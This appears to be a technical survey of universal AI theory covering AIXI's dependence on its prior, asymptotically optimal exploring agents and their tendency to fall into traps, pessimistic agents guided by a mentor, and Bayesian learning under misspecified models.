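In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a Bayesian predictor that uses this prior. Suppose it predicts a sequence of bits generated by a 50-bit program. The true hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−50). Whenever the predictor guesses a bit wrongly, hypotheses with at least half of the remaining weight made the same wrong guess, and it discards them. The remaining weight starts at 1 or less and never falls below 2^(−50), so it can halve at most 50 times, and the predictor makes at most 50 errors, however long the sequence is.

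If the designer switches to another universal machine, a fixed program called a compiler lets the new machine run everything written for the old one. If the compiler is 100 bits long, no complexity rises by more than 100 bits, and the predictor makes at most 150 errors. Results of this kind are called invariance theorems. According to *Universal Intelligence*, the compiler should be short for any reasonable machine.

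A similar guarantee holds for random sequences. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* cites Solomonoff's result that the complexity of the true distribution limits the total squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. The predictions therefore converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 for any computable source, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains.

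### From prediction to action

Hutter's agent AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy under a universal prior. Nobody can run it, because no program can compute *K*, but theorists use it as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper bound on intelligence. The paper describes the universal prior as mathematically motivated rather than arbitrary, and notes that AIXI implicitly resolves the conflict between exploring and exploiting.

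There are two reasons to doubt that an invariance theorem also holds for AIXI. First, the error bound for prediction depends on the logarithm of the true hypothesis's weight, so a weight of 10^(−12) allows only about 40 errors, whereas the grain-of-truth bound on an acting agent's regret divides by the weight itself. Second, an acting agent may never collect the data that would rule out a wrong hypothesis.

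Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no invariance theorem. They did this by constructing universal priors under which AIXI behaves very badly.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter start with any universal prior and any computable policy π. Let ξ be the mixture that the prior defines, which means the average of all environments, weighted by the prior. They then define one more environment, ν:

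- While the agent follows π, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ.
- From the agent's first deviation onwards, ν pays 0 forever.

A program can compute π and can approximate the probabilities in ξ, so ν is itself one of the environments that AIXI's prior covers. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

for some small positive ε. It is still universal, because every environment keeps at least ε/2 times its original weight. (The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows.)

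Suppose the agent has followed π so far, and let *q* be the probability that ξ gave to everything it has seen. By construction, ν gave the data the same probability. The posterior weight of ν is therefore

½q / (½q + (ε/2)q) = 1/(1 + ε)

This is the same after a million steps as after one, because no observation can distinguish ν from ξ while the agent follows π.

Values here are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with 1 for the highest reward at every step. Deviating from π has value 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If the agent continues to follow π, both parts of the mixture predict the same reward. So whenever the expected value of following π is more than ε, the only optimal action is the one that π prescribes.

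For example, let π be the policy of always giving the old treatment, and let ε = 0.01. The doctor gives a weight of 1/1.01, or about 0.990, to the hypothesis that no patient will ever recover again once the doctor tries anything else. Suppose the rest of the mixture gives the new treatment a recovery rate of 70%, which is correct. The doctor then values a switch at about 0.0099 × 0.70 = 0.007, compared with 0.55 for staying with the old treatment. The theorem guarantees that the doctor stays with the old treatment as long as its expected recovery rate is above 1%.

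Colleagues' published results would correct a doctor with the prior Beta(10, 20), but they don't help here because the environment ν predicts the same reports about other doctors' patients as ξ does. The two differ only in what happens after this doctor deviates.

The dogmatic prior can make AIXI worse than random guessing. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. It earns an average of 1/3 per bit, which is well above a small ε, so AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also earns 1/3, while an agent that tossed a coin would earn 1/2.

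Leike and Hutter also show that, for any computable policy and any margin, some universal prior keeps AIXI's value within that margin of the policy's value in every environment. Because rewards are discounted, AIXI only has to imitate the policy for a limited time. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, everything after the first 44 steps contributes less than 0.01 to the value, so 44 steps are enough for a margin of 0.01. There are finitely many histories of that length, and the policy's expected reward after each is positive, so one can choose ε below the smallest of these expected rewards.

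The 2015 proof requires the prior to cover the mixture ξ as if it were a single environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) removes this requirement. For every environment in the class, it considers a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows π but gives zero reward once the agent deviates. It then moves a share 1 − ε of each environment's weight to its copy. The result therefore also applies to priors over smaller classes that include such copies.

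### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's other construction makes every policy optimal. It requires a finite lifetime, meaning that only rewards from the first *m* steps count.

Suppose the agent has two actions. The new machine reads the first *m* bits of each program as a key. At each step where the key has a 1, the machine swaps the two actions before passing the agent's choice to the environment. All keys have the same length, so they have equal weight. The environment therefore receives each action with probability 1/2, independently at each step, whatever the agent chooses.

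With two patients there are four keys: swap neither choice, only the first, only the second, or both. If the first patient recovers after the doctor chose the new treatment, the doctor can't tell whether that patient received it. Even if the doctor could tell, that wouldn't help with the second patient, whose treatment depends on a separate bit. The doctor's choices therefore have no effect on the expected number of recoveries, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

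This construction is more fragile than the dogmatic prior. The designer has to know the lifetime in advance, because the swaps stop after *m* steps. The machine also has no program of *m* bits or fewer, which Leike and Hutter consider unnatural. They note that such a machine is a problem for prediction too, because a bound of more than *m* errors allows all of the first *m* predictions to be wrong.

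### What happens to claims that AIXI is optimal

Before these results, theorists had several arguments for calling AIXI optimal. One was the measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence*, which scores a policy by its value *V* across all computable environments μ:

score(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

They argue that a specialised system such as the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low under this measure, because chess is only one environment among many. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, but only if the agent and the test use the same machine.

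If AIXI's prior and the score are defined with different universal machines, AIXI can score almost as low as any policy can. A reward minimiser has the lowest possible score, and a computable policy can come arbitrarily close to that score by storing the minimiser's first moves in a table. The dogmatic prior for the computable policy then gives AIXI almost the same score. This part of the argument proves only that such a prior exists, because nobody could fill in the table.

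It is much easier to bias the intelligence test by choosing how it weights environments. For any version of AIXI, the test can put a weight of 0.99 on an environment that gives reward 0 forever after that version's first action and 1 forever after any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while some other policies score at least 0.99. Conversely, every computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some machine.

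Another argument was based on Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy has it if the class contains all computable environments.

To see why, suppose a rival policy does better than π in some environment. Then the two policies choose different actions after some shared history. There is a computable environment that produces exactly this history, then gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the agent takes π's action and 0 otherwise. The rival does worse than π there, so it isn't at least as good as π in every environment. For the same reason, a doctor who always gives the worse treatment is Pareto optimal. Leike's thesis extends the proof to policies that choose at random. The proof needs only environments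 with finitely many states, so Pareto optimality is equally uninformative for many smaller classes.

Hutter wrote in 2005 that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Leike concludes that any remaining non-trivial argument for this depends on the choice of prior.

### Are the bad machines unnatural?

A defender of AIXI can reply that nobody would choose these machines. This reply matters because Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as acting on reasonable expectations, so their theory needs a way to determine which expectations are reasonable. In a game from *Universal Intelligence*, a questioner offers twenty $10 notes one at a time, and the player receives each note by answering "yes". Unknown to the player, a "yes" in the thirteenth round leads to death. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the intelligent answer, because experience and Occam's razor both support it. *A Decision Theoretic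 Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. But even someone who accepts it must choose a machine before "simple" has a definite meaning.

The reply has a little experimental support. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) turned the measure into a practical test by sampling programs from one simple machine. The test gave sensible results, and minor changes to the machine did not affect them qualitatively. The paper describes this as a single data point and calls the dependence on the machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure.

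One way to define an unnatural machine is by the length of compilers, the extra bits one machine needs to imitate another. Müller gives an example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. An ordinary machine gives a string of a million random bits a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints this string if its input is 0, and if the input starts with 1, it runs the rest of the input on the ordinary machine. The second machine is also universal, but it gives the string a probability above 1/2. It needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary machine, while the ordinary machine needs about a million to imitate it.

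The next table gives upper bounds on these lengths for the machines discussed here, omitting constants and the description of the ordinary machine. The last row is for the Gödel prior, which Leike added in his thesis.

| Bad machine | Extra bits to run ordinary programs on it | Extra bits to imitate it on the ordinary machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indifference prior, lifetime of 1,000 steps | 1,000 | Description of the lifetime |
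| Dogmatic prior, ε = 0.01 | 7 | Description of π and ε |
| Gödel prior | 0 | Description of the axioms of arithmetic |

A limit on compiler length would exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, but not the dogmatic prior. The dogmatic prior's compiler takes about 7 bits in one direction, since −log₂ 0.01 ≈ 6.6. In the other direction, the length depends mainly on the policy π, and a policy such as "always give the old treatment" has a very short description. Switching to the dogmatic machine raises a predictor's maximum number of errors by only 7, but it can make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy forever. Leike and Hutter add that a length limit wouldn't remove the problem of choosing a machine, because someone would still have to choose the ordinary one.

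The Gödel prior targets AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that Hutter also designed. AIXItl accepts a program only if it finds a sufficiently short formal proof that the program never overstates the reward it will collect. Leike's machine spends some of its time searching for a contradiction in arithmetic, and would output an impossibly high promised reward if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, it never finds one, and its outputs match the ordinary machine's. But arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can't verify any program and has no policy to follow, a problem that compiler length doesn't reveal.

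Müller tried to define natural machines without choosing one first. He imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine, so that it becomes one machine after another by imitating each. Machines that are hard to imitate would come up rarely. If the process settled into fixed long-run frequencies, those frequencies would be natural weights for all machines.

The process doesn't settle into long-run frequencies. Müller constructed an infinite chain of machines in which each one almost always turns into the next, so the process can move along the chain and never return. He also gave a more general reason. Relabelling all outputs, for example by exchanging 0s and 1s, leaves the set of all machines unchanged. Natural weights would therefore have to give a string the same probability as each of its relabelled versions. There are infinitely many of these, so every string would have probability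 zero. Some restricted sets of machines do have long-run frequencies, but relabelling turns any such set into another that is equally good. Müller concludes that no method can completely remove the dependence on the machine.

Leike and Hutter prove only that bad universal priors exist, not that AIXI would behave dogmatically on an ordinary machine. An earlier result by Laurent Orseau, which Leike's thesis also proves, applies to every universal prior, however natural. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other leads to a stretch of zero reward so long that it covers almost all of the future the agent cares about. The agent must eventually stop trying the second action. It always gives the true environment at least its original weight *w*, so it expects a value of at least *w*/2. If it kept trying the second action, it would learn to expect almost nothing from each try,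 and at some point less than *w*/2, which contradicts that lower bound.

Another environment is identical until the agent stops trying the second action, after which that action leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent never finds out, and from then on its value is 0.5 below the optimum. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

### What the agent still learns, and where the threat fails

AIXI keeps part of the guarantee for prediction. While it follows its own policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value with probability 1. The dogmatic doctor ends up with an accurate estimate of 0.55 for the old treatment, and the agent that gets one bit in three right learns to expect that success rate. Neither learns the value of the actions it avoids.

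Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) also rely on this kind of convergence in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. These predictions also converge if the prior contains a grain of truth.

A very short horizon makes AIXI succeed in the bit-prediction task. If the agent cares only about the next reward and knows that π will get the next bit wrong, following π is worth almost nothing. The threat does not deter it, so it deviates, and its first correct guess refutes ν. But this works only because following π sometimes has no expected immediate reward. The old treatment has an expected reward of 0.55 for every patient, so a doctor who cares only about the next patient stays with it.

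The more important exception concerns ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal agent whose prior covers only such environments eventually acts optimally, provided that it looks further ahead as it gets older. For example, if the reward at step *t* has a weight of 1/*t*², the agent plans ahead in proportion to its age. If it takes 100 steps to explore the environment well enough, that is 10% of a horizon of 1,000 steps but only 0.1% of a horizon of 100,000. Exploration eventually takes up such a small share of the horizon that the agent will explore whatever its prior.

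Leike's thesis stresses that the growing horizon is essential. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, a prior can make the agent expect a punishment of 100 steps of zero reward, followed by a return to normal. Such an environment is still ergodic, but the punishment is almost as bad as losing all future reward, since the next 44 steps make up over 99% of the value.

The guarantee also requires a prior that covers only ergodic environments. AIXI's prior includes environments with permanent traps, so a dogmatic version of AIXI can stay stuck even if its actual environment has none. A designer can avoid this by ruling out traps in advance, but the agent will then ignore any real traps when it explores.

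## Does added exploration remove the dependence on the prior, and at what cost?

A Bayes-optimal agent with a universal prior can permanently stop trying an action and so miss a better policy. One remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Several agents do this and eventually act optimally in every computable environment, as long as their prior gives each environment some weight. The prior then mainly affects how long this takes. The drawback is that such an agent also explores traps, meaning situations it can't leave.

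### Weak and strong asymptotic optimality

Let V* be the highest expected discounted reward that any policy can earn from the agent's current position, and let V be what the agent's own policy will earn, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two standards:

- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap V* − V goes to zero in every environment in the class.
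- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero.

For example, suppose the new treatment works for 70% of patients and the old one for 55%, and a doctor gives the old one only to patients 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Only 10 of the first 1,000 patients get the worse treatment, and that share keeps shrinking, so the average gap tends to zero. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the gap is at least 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 just before the doctor treats each of these patients, so the doctor is weakly but not strongly optimal.

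Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI fails to meet even the weak standard, because of the "good enough effect" described earlier. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the effect with a smaller class of environments. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward of 1, and 1/(2(*i*+1)(*i*+2)) to its starting to do so at step *i*, counting from 0.

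With a discount factor of 0.9, one try at step 0 is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying, so the agent explores early. After a failed try at step *n*, the probability that the action will ever yield a reward is 1/(*n*+3). Another try can be worthwhile only if this probability is above 1/11, the threshold in the one-try example. So after a failed try at step 9 or later, the agent never tries again. If the action starts to yield a reward after that, the agent still collects 0.5 per step forever instead of 1.

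### What no agent can achieve

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments if the discount function is computable. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 0.5, "down" gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Three "downs" in a row reduce the agent's value at the start of the run to at most 0.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.36, so a strongly optimal agent can make only finitely many such runs. Now suppose a second environment is identical until after the last of these runs, when three more "downs" in a row would unlock a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes that run, so its value is at most 0.5, while the value of unlocking the reward is about 0.73.

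Some policies meet the weak standard with a constant discount factor, but no computable deterministic policy does. If a program can compute the agent's next action, another program can compute an environment that gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any different action.

If the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, no deterministic policy meets even the weak standard. To find every reward that requires a long detour, the agent would have to explore from step *t* to step 2*t* again and again, which would take up a fixed fraction of its time. In ergodic Markov decision processes, by contrast, a growing horizon makes the Bayes-optimal agent explore enough.

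### Exploring when there is enough to learn

Lattimore and Hutter also constructed a weakly optimal agent for deterministic environments. It has a fixed list of environments and acts as if the first one that fits the data is the true one. At step *t* it starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/*t*, and the burst lasts about log *t* steps. It explores on only about 95 of its first million steps, but it still explores infinitely often, and its bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon.

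BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced in 2014, normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy. But when it expects that exploring for one effective horizon could yield more information than a set threshold, it follows the policy with the highest expected information gain for that long. The effective horizon is the number of steps that contain almost all of the discount weight. At a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the first 44 steps contain 99% of the weight. BayesExp measures information gain by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its posterior after exploring from its posterior before, and it lowers the threshold over time.

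BayesExp's added exploration works if the prior has finite entropy, which means the agent has only a finite amount of information to gain. Exploration then becomes rarer and rarer. When the agent isn't exploring, little remains to learn, so its beliefs about every course of action are roughly accurate. BayesExp is weakly optimal in all computable environments if its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age.

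The prior still has some influence, as the one-try example shows. One try reveals whether the arm is good, so the expected information gain is the entropy of the agent's belief, which is 0.30 for *p* = 0.09. Suppose BayesExp explores as soon as the expected gain exceeds 1/√*t*. The table compares BayesExp with Thompson sampling that keeps each draw for 44 steps.

| Prior probability that the arm is good | Bayes-optimal policy | BayesExp | Thompson sampling, on average |
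| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.09 | Never tries | Step 11 | After about 445 steps |
| 0.001 | Never tries | About step 16,000 | After about 44,000 steps |
| 0.000001 | Never tries | About step 4.6 billion | After about 44 million steps |

Both exploring agents eventually find a good arm, whichever positive prior they start with. But with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that begins at step 16,000 is worth almost nothing at the start.

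Optimism is a simpler remedy when the class of environments is finite. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, use it to construct agents that eventually act optimally in any such class. In the one-try example, an optimistic agent would assume that the arm is good and try it at once.

### Thompson sampling in general environments

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied Thompson sampling that keeps each sampled environment for one effective horizon. This matters because some plans yield reward only after several steps. If the steps of a three-step plan are optimal in only one environment, and that environment has posterior weight 0.01, an agent that redraws at every step completes the plan about once in a million attempts.

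"Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments" proves that, for any countable class of environments, the expected gap between the optimal value V* and the value V of Thompson sampling goes to zero over time in every environment with positive prior weight. This property is called asymptotic optimality in mean.

The proof uses the environments whose posterior weight doesn't fade to zero, which include the true one. The agent keeps drawing each of them, so it always follows their optimal policies with some minimum probability. A Bayesian agent's predictions about the results of its own behaviour become accurate, so its predictions about the results of these policies do too. If the agent draws an environment ρ, the best policy for the true environment would earn about as much in ρ as in the true environment. The optimal policy for ρ earns at least that much in ρ, and it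 earns about the same in the true environment as in ρ. The agent's policy is therefore nearly as good as the best one.

The same mechanism lets an agent overcome the dogmatic prior (ε = 0.01). About one in 101 sampled environments lacks the threatened punishment. If sampling one of these leads the doctor to try the new treatment, the first recovery shows that the punishment isn't real.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it sometimes continues a plan when it should turn back. In a 2016 example by Leike and colleagues, the agent repeatedly tests a two-step detour that might have unlocked a higher reward. After the first step it would do better to return, but it continues because it is following the best policy for the environment it sampled. This lowers its value by 0.045 at a discount factor of 0.9, and it happens infinitely often, though more and more rarely. Leike and colleagues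 left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, and noted that optimality in mean doesn't imply it. Cohen and colleagues later described the agent as weakly optimal, which the 2016 proof does not establish.

The exploration can lose a lot of reward. Suppose there are 101 arms. The first gives a reward of 0.95, one of the others gives 1, and the remaining 99 give nothing. Always choosing the first arm loses 5 over 100 steps compared with always choosing the best arm. Thompson sampling never draws an environment in which the first arm is best, so it never chooses that arm. Even if it redraws at every step, it loses about 50 while searching for the arm that gives 1.

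### When regret grows more slowly than time

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, while regret compares it with the best policy from the start. Leike and colleagues connected the two through a condition called recoverability. This condition compares an agent that follows the worst possible policy up to step *t* and then switches to the optimal one with an agent that is optimal throughout. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from step *t* onward goes to zero as *t* grows.

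Any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable, the discount weights are positive and decreasing, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Sublinear regret means that the agent's average loss per step goes to zero.

With a constant discount factor, recoverability is a very strong condition, because the horizon stays fixed and recovery has to become ever faster. A growing horizon makes the condition easier to satisfy. With discount weights of e^(−√t)/√t, 99% of the remaining weight falls within about the next 940 steps at step 10,000, and within about the next 9,200 at step 1,000,000. A recovery that takes 100 steps then fills 11% of the horizon at step 10,000 but only 1% at step 1,000,000.

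### A strongly optimal agent

The 2011 impossibility result does not cover agents that choose at random. An agent that explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t* still explores infinitely often, although the probability goes to zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used random exploration in their design of Inq, short for "inquisitive reinforcement learner".

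Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, each planned to maximize expected information gain. The probability that it takes the next step of an expedition is proportional to that expected gain, up to a limit that falls with the expedition's length. Inq decides again at each step because committing to long expeditions would repeatedly lower the agent's value. For a three-step expedition, the limit is 1/36 per step, so the probability of completing it through these decisions alone is at most 1 in 46,656.

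Because the total information Inq can gain is finite, its probability of exploring goes to zero. That probability depends on the expected information gain, so the expected gain from even the most informative expedition must also go to zero. Inq's predictions for every course of action over a fixed horizon then become accurate, and the best policy under those predictions is nearly optimal. To make the prior's entropy finite, Cohen, Catt and Hutter gave environments weights proportional to 2^(−K(1+ε)), with a small positive ε, instead of 2^(−K).

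| Agent | Standard it meets | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIXI | Neither weak nor strong | – |
| BayesExp | Weak | Finite-entropy prior, horizon grows more slowly than age |
| Thompson sampling | In mean, but not strong | Countable class |
| Inq | Strong | Finite-entropy prior, bounded horizon |

No computable policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, so Inq is also uncomputable, although versions for smaller classes of environments can be run. In simulated grids with one source of reward, an approximation of Inq did about as well as BayesExp. It matched Thompson sampling on a 10 × 10 grid and beat it on a 20 × 20 grid. Thompson sampling probably fell behind on the larger grid because it moved at random whenever it drew an environment whose reward was too far away for its planner to reach.

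Recent work on universal agents has also returned to Bayesian agents that plan with their own beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues proved in 2025 that groups of their self-predicting agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is approximately the best response to its own beliefs, though these could still be wrong about actions the agents never take. Leike had earlier shown that agents based on Thompson sampling converge to approximate Nash equilibria, where each policy is nearly the best response to what the others actually do.

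### Why thorough exploration leads into traps

Suppose that in the one-try example, trying the unknown arm also destroys the known arm if the unknown arm is bad. At *p* = 0.09, trying the unknown arm is worth only 10 × 0.09 = 0.9, compared with 5 for staying with the known arm. BayesExp and Thompson sampling still try the unknown arm eventually, and with probability 0.91 they get no reward from then on. They still count as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better from that position. An agent that destroys itself on its first step meets the strong standard for the same reason.

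Cohen and colleagues proved that this danger is general. They first proved a "try everything" lemma. If a situation that a program can recognise keeps recurring, a strongly optimal agent must carry out every computable plan from that situation infinitely often. Suppose the agent stopped trying one of these plans after *n* times. Some computable environment matches the true one until the plan is next carried out, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would never discover that reward, so it would not be strongly optimal in that environment.

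For example, if a strongly optimal doctor can prescribe a lethal dose to each new patient, the doctor will do so infinitely often, because in some computable environment the next lethal dose leads to perfect recoveries for everyone afterwards.

The lemma assumes that the agent's value in the true environment doesn't approach the maximum of 1, since an agent earning almost the maximum would have no reason to look for more. Cohen and colleagues call this the "No Heaven" assumption. They add that BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq try everything even without this assumption.

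Suppose that each time a certain situation recurs, some plan would destroy the agent with probability at least 0.01. The agent's chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is below 1 in 20,000. This leads to the main theorem, that with probability 1 the agent is either destroyed or eventually becomes what Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated, meaning it can no longer destroy itself. For weakly optimal agents, the result applies to opportunities for destruction that make up a lasting share of all steps.

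The theorem does not specify when the disaster will happen, and it defines "incapacitated" broadly. An agent counts as incapacitated if it loses access to its only means of self-destruction, even if it can still do everything else. Cohen and colleagues reply that for an advanced agent in the real world, losing every means of self-destruction would mean a huge loss of ability. The argument also depends on the agent treating every computable environment as possible. A designer could exclude environments that reward lethal doses, but the agent's safety would then depend on its prior again. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring when the risk seems too high.

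### Pessimism and a mentor

An agent can avoid reckless exploration by letting a mentor explore instead. In the same paper, Cohen and colleagues describe one such agent, Mentee, which hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. With a bounded horizon, Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero.

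In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) made the agent's own choices more cautious. Their agent ranks environments by posterior weight and keeps the most probable ones until their total weight exceeds β. It then follows the policy whose lowest value across these environments is highest. With β = 0.95, it would try the arm that might destroy the known one only if it gave the good case a probability above 0.95, compared with 0.5 for the Bayes-optimal policy.

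To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one environment and one model of the mentor from its posterior. It hands control to the mentor if the mentor would earn more in that environment than the agent's worst-case value plus a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter proved that this agent's value eventually reaches at least the mentor's, and that its requests for help become vanishingly rare. They also proved a safety guarantee that holds for the agent's whole life. For any event in a chosen complexity class, the designer can set β high enough to make it arbitrarily unlikely that the agent ever causes the event for the first time. The designer doesn't have to specify which events are bad, but the guarantee doesn't prevent the mentor from causing them.

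These results require positive prior weight on the true environment and on the mentor's actual policy, and rewards that stay above some positive minimum. The general agent is also too demanding to compute. Because the agent avoids new events, good or bad, it can miss improvements that the mentor never demonstrates. If the mentor never tries the unknown arm, an agent with *p* = 0.09 can match the mentor's total of 5 without discovering that 10 was available.

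## What happens when the true environment is outside the prior altogether?

The exploring agents in the previous section eventually do well because their priors give the true environment some weight. A practical agent usually considers a much smaller family of models, which may not include the true environment. If it doesn't, the agent's posterior moves towards the models that predict its data best. The best action under those models can still be poor in the true environment, and in some environments the agent switches between models forever.

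### The closest model

Suppose a doctor only reads other doctors' results and assumes that the new treatment works for either 40% or 80% of patients. It actually works for 70%. Each recovery multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by 0.8/0.4 = 2, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. The logarithm of the odds therefore rises by an average of

0.7 × log 2 − 0.3 × log 3 = 0.156

per patient. After 200 patients it has risen by about 31, which corresponds to odds of about 30 trillion to 1. The doctor is now almost certain of a recovery rate that is wrong.

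Berk proved in 1966 that a posterior generally behaves in this way. The result uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a model *f* from the true distribution *g*,

KL(g ‖ f) = Σ g(y) · log( g(y) / f(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible observations *y*. It is zero only if *f* and *g* are the same. In the example it is 0.184 for the 40% model and 0.028 for the 80% model, and the difference is the 0.156 above. If the data come independently from *g*, the log-odds between two models grow in proportion to the difference between their divergences. The posterior therefore concentrates on the model with the smallest divergence. If several models are equally close, it may never settle on one of them.

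Having the true environment outside the prior does little harm to a doctor who only wants to predict. With equal prior weights on the two models, the doctor gives any sequence of results at least half the probability that the better model gives it. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so the doctor's total log loss is at most log 2, or 0.69, above the better model's, whatever process produced the results. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, found something similar for much larger families. In the worst case, a good predictor falls short of the best model in the family by about the same amount whether or not the data come from that family.

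### When the closest model depends on the action

An agent that acts has no single closest model, because a model can be accurate about one action and inaccurate about another. Nyarko showed in 1991 that, for this reason, a seller with a wrong model of demand can keep changing its price forever. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) gives a numerical version of this example.

A seller can charge 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, so its average revenue is 68 at the lower price and 20 at the higher. The seller assumes that average sales are *a* − *b* × price, with *a* between 33 and 40 and *b* between 3 and 3.5. The true averages require *a* = 42 and *b* = 4, which the seller considers impossible.

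While the seller charges 2, the best-fitting line is 40 − 3 × price. It predicts sales at that price exactly, but it also predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100. So the seller raises the price to 10 and sells only 2 units. Lines that fit this result, such as 37 − 3.5 × price, predict a revenue of 60 at a price of 2 and 20 at a price of 10, so the seller lowers the price to 2 again.

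Once the seller has plenty of data, the best-fitting line depends on how often it has charged each price. The line makes 10 look better if the seller has charged it in fewer than one period in 36, and makes 2 look better if it has charged 10 more often than that. A seller who maximises immediate revenue therefore keeps returning to 10 about once every 36 periods, however long it has been learning. This costs the seller an average of 48/36 (about 1.33) per period.

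The seller cannot detect the mistake from its total revenue. At the balance point, the best-fitting line is 40 − 3.33 × price, which predicts a revenue of 66.7 at either price. The seller's actual average is also 66.7, because frequent revenues 1.3 above the prediction at the lower price offset rare ones 46.7 below it at the higher price.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo turned this balance into a general definition. Let σ(*a*) be the probability that the agent takes action *a*. The distance of a model θ from the truth is now an average over the agent's own actions:

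K(σ, θ) = Σₐ σ(a) · KL( true outcomes of a ‖ outcomes of a under θ )

The probabilities σ form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief μ such that

- every action that the agent takes has the highest expected reward under μ
- μ gives weight only to models that minimise K(σ, θ).

In the pricing example, the only equilibrium is to charge 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36.

An action the agent never takes has no weight in K, so the agent can believe anything about it that its family of models allows. An equilibrium can therefore involve incomplete learning even when the family contains the truth. When it doesn't, the agent can also be permanently wrong about actions it takes all the time.

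Some wrong models still lead to the best action. Esponda and Pouzo consider a worker who pays a progressive tax but believes that the marginal rate is the same at every income. Suppose the tax on an income *z* is *z*²/4, and effort *x* costs *x*²/4 and yields an average income of *x*. The best effort is then 1. If the worker assumes that tax is a fixed share of income, they learn the average rate, which is half the marginal rate, and choose an effort of 4/3. If they instead fit a line with an intercept, they learn the correct marginal rate at their own income and choose an effort of 1, even though the true tax schedule is curved.

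Esponda and Pouzo's main result is that if the agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. They assume that the agent maximises its immediate reward and that small random changes in payoffs, which the agent sees before acting, prevent tiny changes in belief from causing large jumps in behaviour. They also assume that if a model rules out an event that can happen, some models arbitrarily close to it allow that event. For agents that plan ahead, the proof also requires all the best-fitting models to make the same predictions about the actions the agent takes, so that the agent has no reason left to experiment.

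The theorem doesn't guarantee that behaviour will settle down. Under the same condition on the best-fitting models, Esponda and Pouzo proved only that behaviour converges to a given equilibrium from some prior, if the agent may make mistakes that shrink to zero over time. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) describes their result more loosely, as convergence to equilibrium "under moderate conditions".

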